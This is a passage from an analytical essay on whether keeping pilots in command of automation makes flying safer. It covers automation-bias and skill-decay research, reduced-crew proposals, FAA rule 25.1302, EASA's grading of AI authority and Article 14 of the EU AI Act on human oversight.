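Billings's claim that keeping pilots in command makes flights safer is a factual one, and it could be false even if he was right about fairness. A pilot with full authority can use it badly or fail to notice when to use it.

Eight years before Billings's first report, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, had explained in *Ironies of Automation* how this could happen. The paper is mainly about operators in industrial plants but takes some examples from flight decks.

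### The tasks left over

Engineers who think operators are unreliable will try to replace them, but can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operators keep the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of difficult jobs. They also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge found this ironic because automation removes the everyday work that once prepared operators for these duties.

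An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Operators who have only monitored for years may be novices again when they take over. They usually take over because something has gone wrong, which takes more skill to handle than normal operation.

Operators' understanding of the process also fades. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has just been called to the controls by an alarm has to act without that preparation. Bainbridge also noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once done the work by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

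She cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An automatic alarm can monitor the display, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log of the readings does not solve this, because people can write down a number without noticing what it is.

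If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the people operating it have no good way to check those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge called this task impossible, which is a little too strong. Some errors are obvious, as in Kuflik's example of the mountain, but many are harder to see.

Bainbridge wanted to keep the operators. She suggested letting them run the process by hand for part of each shift, or having them practice on a simulator if that was impractical, and she wanted computers to support their decisions. She thought failures that develop within seconds required a reliable automatic response. She also suspected that the most successful systems, which rarely need human help, might need the most spending on training.

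Bainbridge's analysis supports Billings's demand that pilots be involved, but it makes his demand that they be in command harder to defend on safety grounds. As automation improves, the person in command gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention, so they may get worse at judging when to overrule it.

### Do pilots check the machine?

Psychologists call it "complacency" when people monitor a machine too little because it usually works. "Automation bias" means relying on what the machine reports instead of looking for other evidence. A person can then miss a problem that the machine has not reported, or act on a report that is wrong.

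In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced Complacency* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people catch the faults that automation misses. Volunteers who were not pilots did two flying tasks by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges for them and sometimes missed a fault. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability caught about 33 percent of the missed faults, while those whose system switched between high and low reliability caught about 82 percent. The problem largely disappeared when watching the gauges was the only task, apparently because people with other work to do gave less attention to gauges the system was already watching.

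One possible remedy is to give work back to people when they are not busy. Gawron describes an experiment in which 24 students did better when the amount of automation changed with their workload, but the advantage was significant only in the early trials.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator for *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998). The automation failed to carry out some of the pilots' instructions, such as a change of altitude. The pilots missed about 55 percent of these failures, even though their displays showed the correct information. Later, a false message warned of an engine fire while the other engine indications stayed normal. Pilots shut down the engine anyway, and about two-thirds of them afterwards remembered at least one supporting sign that had not been there.

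The researchers had told some of the pilots that they would have to justify their performance. This made no significant difference, although imposing accountability did help in Skitka's experiment with simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors. Professional pilots may already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them, or careful pilots may be more likely to say that they feel accountable.

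When the researchers repeated the work with two-pilot crews in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), the crews were about as prone to automation bias as pilots working alone. Two pilots who both trust the same display are not independent checks on it. Neither special training nor on-screen reminders to verify the information had any effect.

*In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) advises air traffic controllers to maintain a "proper paranoia" about even very reliable machines. The advice is sound, but these experiments suggest that people will find it hard to follow for long. Barshi also wants designers to stop building automation that changes state silently, which would require less of controllers.

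### Which skills fade?

Bainbridge predicted that both manual and mental skills would decline. Casner, Geven and colleagues compared the two kinds of skill in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation, graded the flying, and asked the pilots what they were thinking about.

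The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Those who let their minds wander more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

Haslbeck and Hoermann found a clearer loss of manual skill in *Flying the Needles* (2016). They asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to follow a landing beam by hand in a simulator, without the usual guidance, and measured how far they strayed from it. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

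The two results are compatible. A pilot can stray further from the beam than a colleague and still land safely, so precise measurements of 126 pilots could reveal a decline that grades given to 16 would miss. However, neither study followed the same pilots over the years. Long-haul and short-haul pilots also differ in more than practice, and fatigue and aircraft size might affect their performance too.

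Casner and colleagues' result is the more relevant to the Air France 447 crash, because the crew first needed to understand what was happening. It is also stronger evidence for keeping pilots involved than for keeping them in command.

A US government and industry group drew on a much wider range of evidence in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013). It examined 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports, and observers' records from more than 9,000 ordinary flights. Gawron quotes its conclusions that pilots "sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene", and that they continued to confuse autopilot modes and make errors programming the flight management system. The problems described in Bainbridge's paper and Billings's first report were still present 30 and 22 years later, respectively.

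They also occur in small private aircraft. In November 2026, a US safety committee warned that autopilots can hide a build-up of ice or a fuel imbalance by compensating for it, as the autopilot did on the China Airlines 747 near San Francisco. The committee estimated that private and other non-airline flying has about 40 accidents a year in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into terrain (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). It listed reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying among the causes, but said that better displays of the aircraft's surroundings had helped reduce such accidents.

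### When should the human not have the last word?

Sheridan, the MIT engineer, doubted that "human-centered automation" was a single idea. In *Human Centered Automation: Oxymoron or Common Sense?* (1995), he went through the meanings people gave the phrase and found an objection to each. These meanings included keeping the operator in the control loop, making the operator's job easier, reducing human error, and keeping the operator as the final authority.

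These aims can require opposite designs. An engineer who wants to reduce human error might stop pilots from exceeding the aircraft's limits, while one who wants pilots to have final authority would let them. Both could call their designs human-centered. Sheridan also thought that giving people final authority was sometimes the wrong aim, because they monitor poorly and can be too slow or unreliable for certain decisions. The nuclear industry's ten-minute rule keeps operators from intervening at the start of an emergency for the same reason.

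Sawaragi (2002), in *Human-Automation Coordination Mediated by Reciprocal Sociality*, cited Sheridan's doubts and called Billings's concept a mirage. Sawaragi proposed treating people and machines as equal partners that negotiate. This would not solve the problem, because partners who disagree when the aircraft is near the ground still need a rule about who prevails.

The doctrine is hard to test and apply because people use it to mean different things. Its defenders can explain a crash by saying that the pilots were poorly informed if they overruled the automation, or that they lacked command if the automation caused the crash. Researchers can test only narrower claims, such as whether pilots have fewer accidents when they have the final say over a particular decision.

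Outside aviation, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that each measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations.

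The losses were in decision tasks, such as judging whether an image was fake. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed signs of a gain. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong times.

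Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite these results as evidence against the common assumption that a "human in the loop" makes a system safe. They infer that better AI models may lead to poorer outcomes, but this does not follow. Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time and a person using it is right 78 percent. A new model is right 95 percent of the time, and a person using it 90 percent. The person now lowers accuracy by five percentage points instead of two, but the accuracy of the person and AI together still rises from 78 to 90 percent.

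The meta-analysis covered experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI has improved a lot since. People probably now make the results worse in many tasks where they once helped. But in most of the experiments, people made a series of separate judgments and were scored on how many were right. A pilot who contributes little on most flights may save everyone aboard on one of them. An average over ordinary cases would barely reflect this, and few of the experiments included a failing machine that the person had to rescue.

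### The accidents that did not happen

Defenders of human command rely on these rescues as evidence. According to the 2013 review, crews dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 percent of normal flights, and the aviation system depends on pilots routinely handling such problems. When a crew succeeds, the only record may be an entry in the maintenance log, while investigators write hundreds of pages about a crew that fails.

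Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, in NASA's *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), tried to show how lopsided this record is. Over ten years, airliners made about 244 million flights and had 388 accidents. If human error caused 80 percent of the accidents and crews handled malfunctions on 20 percent of the flights, the ratio of successes to failures is:

(244,000,000 × 0.2) ÷ (388 × 0.8) ≈ 157,000

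This is a good reply to anyone who counts only pilots' errors, but it does not mean that pilots prevented 157,000 crashes for each one they caused. Most malfunctions are minor, and a computer could have handled many of them. To know how many lives the crews saved, researchers would need to know what would have happened without them.

When a crew prevents an accident, the event can easily go unnoticed. The Lion Air crew brought the 737 MAX with the faulty vane safely from Bali, and if mechanics had replaced the vane that night, hardly anyone outside the airline might have heard of the incident.

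Comparing accident rates before and after automation does not solve the problem either. Airlines introduced glass cockpits in roughly the same decades as better engines, better warning systems and training in how crews should work together. Accident rates fell a great deal, but nobody can say reliably how much each change contributed. No airline randomly gave only some of its pilots the final say.

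Serious accidents are also too rare for a quick trial. Suppose that two-pilot airliners have one fatal accident in every five million flights, and a regulator wants to show that some new arrangement is no worse. If its true rate were the same, the chance of seeing no accident in n flights would be:

(1 − 1 ÷ 5,000,000)ⁿ

A regulator would need about 15 million flights without a fatal accident to be 95 percent confident that the new arrangement was at least as safe as the current one. At 1,000 flights a day, that would take 41 years. In practice, regulators have to rely on simulators, analysis and judgment.

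### One pilot awake

A European regulator has had to make that kind of judgment because of manufacturers' plans for flying with smaller crews. On long flights today, airlines carry extra pilots so some can sleep while two stay at the controls. Under extended minimum-crew operations, an airliner could carry only two pilots, with one resting during cruise while the other flew alone. Both would be at the controls for takeoff and landing.

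The proposal keeps one pilot at the controls, so it tests how much safety depends on having a second pilot rather than whether airliners need a pilot at all. It also stretches the idea of command, because the pilot in command could be asleep for much of the flight. The captain of Air France 447 was also resting, but he had left two pilots in the cockpit.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to study flying with one pilot at the controls. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on a large survey of pilots, interviews with industry, earlier research and two sets of simulator experiments. The researchers examined flight scenarios ranging from a routine handover to an engine failure, and asked what would compensate for the absence of a second pilot.

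One experiment used an A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and the grogginess that follows sleep. The other used an A350 simulator to assess pilots' workload, awareness and decisions in normal flight and during failures (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*). The pilot who stayed at the controls worked a 150-minute shift, five times as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could effectively watch an uneventful display.

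Eighty percent of the crews in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Two-pilot crews are not always alert either. Three in four European pilots reported such microsleeps in a union survey, according to *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines*, an article on the German news site airliners.de. But with two pilots at the controls, one may notice if the other falls asleep.

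A second pilot also notices when a colleague falls ill. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues knew of no single instrument that could recognize every kind of incapacitation. Eye trackers may fail if the pilot wears sunglasses, and software that looks for strange inputs has no data during a long cruise when no inputs are needed. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but might miss subtle confusion, and cargo flights often have no flight attendants.

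Waking the other pilot does not immediately restore a two-person crew. Grogginess after waking can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes, and people judge their own recovery badly. Under the experimental procedure, pilots were supposed to wait before taking part in decisions, but most had difficulty doing so during a failure. Some thought the rule was especially unrealistic for a captain, who must answer for decisions made during the wait but may decide badly if he or she joins in too soon.

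A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, people can typically think and act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds afterward. The resting pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask within that time. Healthy pilots also need a toilet about every two hours, and the pilot at the controls cannot leave to use one.

In one failure scenario, the pilot flying alone chose an unsuitable diversion airport and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. This is only one case, but it shows how a second pilot can help catch a mistake. It does not contradict the 2001 finding about automation bias, because the second pilot was checking a colleague's reasoning instead of reading the same false message.

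Some results were more favorable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just ended a rest period early, and the experiment found no effect of grogginess on performance. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, and so few pilots took part that the experiment could easily have missed a dangerous difference.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". That is weaker than finding that one pilot is less safe. The manufacturers had not given them details of the new systems meant to support a lone pilot, so they could not judge how well the systems would work. EASA accepted the conclusion but noted that it used current cockpit design as its reference.

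Where regulators place the burden of proof may therefore matter more than the evidence itself. In 1984, the US regulator began allowing some Cessna business jets that normally required two pilots to fly with one. It reasoned that no data specifically showed a loss of safety, and it hoped the exemption would produce more data. EASA also lacked decisive data in 2025 but made the opposite decision. Its caution is easier to justify because an airliner carries far more people, and they have not chosen to take part in a trial.

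In September 2026, the United States reversed its policy on single-pilot exemptions for older Citation jets. The FAA cited safety concerns and widespread failure to comply with the exemptions in its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026). *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reported that two groups representing business aviation and Citation pilots asked the agency to release its data. Non-compliance is a good reason to end an exemption, but it does not show whether a properly trained pilot who followed the conditions was less safe than a crew of two.

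The financial case for the airliner proposal is also unsettled. In *Aeromedical concerns about extended minimum crew operations*, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) report that the proposal's supporters hope for lower costs and longer flights. Rutten and colleagues described it as a way to reduce the number of pilots on long-haul flights, but they expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they saw no sign of that.

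EASA has postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). In the meantime, it wants to develop "smart cockpit" equipment that reduces workload and monitors pilots' alertness, and to test it with two pilots on board. This would produce useful data, but a monitor that works well with two pilots on board may not be an adequate substitute for an alert second pilot.

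The summary of EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* lists 12 new rulemaking tasks, none of them on smaller crews. But in December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' unions in a campaign against smaller crews. Manufacturers were still proposing them, with the support of some airlines, according to the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

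## How do current rules for aircraft and AI use the idea?

Regulators had to decide what to require of cockpit automation before anyone could measure how many crashes human command prevents. After the Nagoya crash in 1994, the FAA formed a team to study how crews and automation worked together on airliners from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. Sarter and Woods advised the team. In its 1996 report, the team thanked Billings and listed the 1991 memorandum among its references. The team therefore knew his work, but this does not show which of its recommendations came from him.

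### From a report to a rule

The FAA team heard concerns about mode awareness on every aircraft it studied. It also found that during certification, the process by which regulators approve a design, officials checked whether a cockpit would overload its crew but paid much less attention to the mistakes the crew might make because of the design.

For example, during the A320's certification, someone pointed out that a descent angle and a descent rate looked alike on its control panel. Officials approved the panel anyway because they believed the other displays and the crew's procedures would make up for any confusion. After the Strasbourg crash, the team thought this belief was probably wrong, although nobody has established that such a mix-up caused the accident.

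Designers had also expected crews in trouble to switch the automation off and fly by hand, but some switched it on instead. Just before an A310 crashed at Bucharest in 1995, its pilots tried to engage the autopilot to recover from an extreme bank. This complicates Billings's argument because a pilot with full authority can use that authority to hand control to automation that cannot help.

The report made 51 recommendations, according to Hansard (1997), the record of the British Parliament. One was that regulators should check whether new designs might cause errors. The team said people easily agreed that automation should be human-centered but found it much harder to agree on how to achieve this.

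That recommendation took 17 years to become a US rule. A working group of regulators and industry proposed a text in 2004, and Europe adopted it in 2006. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) then added it to the US standards for airliners as rule 25.1302. Meanwhile, the FAA had rewritten its separate rule on autopilots, which since 2006 has required displays to show mode changes and prohibited autopilots that create a hazard when the crew pushes against them on the controls, as the crew did at Nagoya.

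### What rule 25.1302 demands

Rule 25.1302 covers the equipment that pilots use from their seats. The manufacturer must show that a trained crew can safely do everything the equipment is for, with each device alone and with all of them together. eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* sets out the detailed requirements, which match some of Billings's principles much better than others.

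| Billings's principle | What the rule requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot is in command | The crew can intervene in a way that suits the task | Whether the pilot must be able to overrule the automation |
| The pilot is involved | Nothing directly | Whether the pilot has enough real work to stay alert |
| The pilot is informed | The crew has the information it needs, in a clear and usable form | Whether the automation must give reasons |
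| The pilot can monitor predictable automation | Behavior that matters to the flight is predictable and unambiguous | How much training a pilot may need to predict it |
| The automation monitors the pilot | Where practicable, the equipment helps the crew manage errors | Slips in manual flying, and reckless or malicious acts |
| Each knows the other's intent | Nothing directly | Whether the automation must show what it plans to do |

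Requiring that crews be able to intervene is weaker than requiring that they be in command. It does not settle the argument between Airbus and Boeing, because a pilot held at 2.5 g can still intervene in many ways. The awareness requirement is also narrow. Pilots must be able to see the effects of their own actions, but the clause does not mention what the automation does on its own. A system like MCAS would have to satisfy the more general requirements for necessary information and predictable behavior.

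Under the rule, "predictable" means predictable to a trained crew. The FAA's guidance lets manufacturers assume that pilots have trained on the equipment and passed their checks. This is reasonable, since no one can understand an airliner without training. But most of the pilots whom Sarter and Woods tested were also trained and qualified, and many could not predict what the autothrottle would do.

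The same guidance calls for closer scrutiny of designs that are new, complex or tightly connected to other systems. In 1996, Billings blamed automation problems on two closely similar properties, complexity and coupling. The guidance is not mandatory, and manufacturers may propose other ways to comply.

None of the companies and groups that commented opposed the draft rule, but Cessna complained that its criteria were highly subjective and that regulators had little experience applying them. The FAA replied that having no criteria caused more disagreement, and that the methods would improve with use. Cessna also worried that the flight manual would have to describe every function of every device. The FAA answered that the installed equipment should give crews most of what they need, so a manufacturer cannot rely on the manual to make up for a confusing display.

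The rule affects the fleet slowly. As the avionics company Garmin pointed out, most certification projects change an existing aircraft, and a change that regulators do not consider significant may not have to meet newer requirements. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX, a new version of an old design, in 2012, the year before the rule took effect.

The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of its 2003 design standard for systems the agency buys, covers a different kind of equipment but follows Billings more closely. It requires that automation never remove the user from command, citing Billings and giving his reasons. It also requires that users have meaningful work. However, it only recommends that users be able to override the automation, and it makes an exception when they would have too little time to decide, so the machine may still have final control in a fast emergency.

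### What Congress changed after the 737 MAX

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's path or speed without a pilot's command. Manufacturers must also describe such systems in the flight manual, and they face civil penalties if they knowingly withhold safety-critical information.

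This turns Billings's principle that pilots must be informed into a legal duty for the company that has the information. It is also a step towards the accountability Nissenbaum wanted, because the law no longer holds only the operator responsible when the operator lacked that information.

The Act also directed the FAA to require safety assessments that assume realistic pilot response times, which Boeing's assessment of MCAS had not done. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) later standardized how manufacturers assess aircraft systems, including flight controls.

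Another provision required newly certified airliners to have an alerting system that helps crews decide which problem to deal with first. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting certification when the deadline arrived at the end of 2022. Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add a further check on the angle of attack and a way to silence a false stall warning. One argument for the exemption was that similar cockpits help pilots who move between versions of the same aircraft. But it also let an old design keep its old alerts, even though the law was written in response to the MAX crashes.

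These changes mostly give the pilot better information and make the manufacturer accountable for withholding it. They neither alter who is in command nor require that pilots stay involved.

### How Europe grades authority

Rule 25.1302 relies on engineers being able to predict how equipment will behave. That is harder with machine learning, in which a system learns its behavior from data. EASA has been developing guidance for such systems, and in its 2024 concept paper it graded them by what the AI does and how much authority the person keeps. The table uses an invented example of an aircraft that has to divert to another airport.

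| Level | What the AI might do | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Highlight the airports within range | Full |
| 1B, assistance with decisions | Recommend one of them | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Fly to the airport the pilot chooses | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Choose an airport and turn towards it while the pilot supervises | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded autonomy | Divert alone, and alert a person if something goes wrong | Limited |
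| 3B, unsupervised autonomy | Divert with nobody supervising | None |

Billings could have accepted the EASA levels that give the pilot full authority, provided that the pilot also stayed involved. An autopilot following a selected heading already works much like level 2A. Level 2B, which gives the pilot only partial authority, is harder to reconcile with his view of responsibility. EASA's levels do not resolve this difficulty, because the pilot in command would still be legally responsible for the whole flight.

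At level 2B, EASA expects the person and the AI to share an understanding of the situation and to redistribute tasks as it changes. This is closer than rule 25.1302 to Billings's requirement that pilot and automation know each other's intent. But level 2B also allows the AI to adapt, and Billings distrusted adaptability in cockpit decision systems, since a pilot may find it hard to monitor a system whose share of the work keeps changing.

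In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, under the reference NPA 2025-07. They apply to levels 1 and 2 and leave the more autonomous systems for later. They cover how developers should test a learning system, how people should work with it, and how to assess its ethical effects. Consultation ran until February 2026, and the proposal is not binding unless EASA adopts it in final form. EASA also planned a second proposal to apply the general framework to particular areas, such as aircraft design and air traffic management.

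### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EASA wrote its proposal partly to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants and AI used as a safety component in certain products. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively during use.

The supplier must design the system so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to ignore or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. The organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Much of this resembles what Billings wanted for pilots, but Article 14 lets the measures vary with the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, so it does not guarantee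 everyone the same degree of control.

Article 14 also mentions automation bias, and requires suppliers to enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. Awareness may not be enough to prevent this bias, since neither training nor on-screen reminders reduced it in the 2001 experiments with airline crews.

The duty to provide a way to stop an AI system suits some jobs better than others. If an employer stops its hiring software, the applications can wait. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can park or pause aircraft in flight. Stopping the software that keeps them apart is safe only if controllers can do that work without it.

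These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 mostly does not apply directly to civil aviation. The Act leaves aviation products to their own legislation, but it amended that legislation so that future rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Article 14 will therefore affect airline pilots mainly through how EASA and the European Commission apply it in aviation rules.

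### Does a person with a button have control?

A rule can more easily require that a person be able to intervene than that the intervention be useful. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a "gate", where the system does nothing until a person approves, from a "switch", where the system acts by default and a person can stop or redirect it. These correspond to Billings's management by consent and management by exception, and levels five and six of Sheridan's scale mark the boundary between them.

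Billings leaned towards requiring a person's approval before the automation acts. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the EU AI Act is about a person's ability to intervene in or stop a system, and that having to click "approve" on every decision does not make someone an overseer. They are right about people who approve without looking. But they define an overseer as someone who is prepared to monitor a system and in a position to intervene, and a careful approver who refuses bad recommendations seems to meet that definition. Safety depends on whether the person can recognize and prevent a bad decision, which is possible under either arrangement.

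They also consider decisions too fast for either arrangement, such as emergency braking in a self-driving car. A person can still set the conditions for braking in advance and adjust them later. Envelope protection in an airliner is similar, except that engineers choose the limits and the pilot cannot adjust them.

Wilson and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop". They trace the idea to engineers such as Sheridan, whose diagrams showed an actual loop in which information went from a robot's sensors to a person, and the person's instructions went back to the robot's motors. They take from Billings and other automation researchers a distinction between receiving information and having control. In everyday speech, a colleague who is "in the loop" only gets copies of the emails. A company can therefore use the phrase for someone who only sees the decisions, while customers imagine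 someone who controls them.

The law may reward this ambiguity. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". A company therefore has a reason to give a person some part in the process, however small. They also cite Ben Green's argument that requiring human oversight can make flawed algorithms look legitimate without making them safer.

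Their criticism applies better to a bank or an employer than to a cockpit. A pilot who turns an aircraft sees the heading change and can correct it, so the pilot is part of a real control loop. An employer who rejects an applicant may never learn how well that person would have done the job. Changing the phrase would not give the employer this information, but it might make the lack of it more obvious.

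Wilson and colleagues want anyone who claims that a system has human oversight to specify who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any meaningful effect. They also propose studying how often people override the systems they use at work. Those figures would need careful interpretation, because someone who never overrides an excellent system may be doing the job well, and frequent overrides may make the results worse.

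### The controller's case

Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful that organizations can make oversight work, and they offer a template for describing it. They group the requirements under monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, the overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must be able to act, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness, and a suitable action must be available in time. These requirements are essentially the knowledge and control needed for moral responsibility, described in enough detail for an organization to check them.

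One of their worked examples is air traffic control with AI that predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, detects possible collisions and recommends new routes. Controllers watch the recommendations as part of their ordinary work and can override or ignore them. Supervisors watch several sectors of airspace and can merge or split them to even out the workload. Engineers keep records of the wind estimates and other data used for each prediction to find out why one was wrong.

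The template is useful for finding weak points. In this example, controllers may be too busy to check the AI, and may not know which checks are the supervisor's job. But the researchers filled in the template themselves and did not test the arrangement with working controllers. They showed that the template can describe oversight in a demanding job, but not that the oversight would prevent collisions.

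The example also has a problem that a template cannot fix. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the AI could spare controllers from working out flight paths in their heads, but controllers would need that skill to spot a bad prediction. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that using AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. In ten years, controllers would still have the same formal authority, even if few of them could tell when to use it.

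Neither paper defines command, but each implies a test for it. Wilson and colleagues would want evidence that the controller can see a developing conflict early enough to act, and that overriding the AI changes where the aircraft go. Gaube and colleagues would want all their conditions for monitoring and intervention to hold during a busy shift, and duties to be clearly divided between controller and supervisor.

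Even that would fall short of what Billings meant. Gaube and colleagues count oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, which an overseer can do by reporting a problem to someone with more power. Billings's controller would also need the final say over the aircraft in the sector. In dense traffic, that would require limiting the number of aircraft so that a person could keep them safely apart if the software failed.
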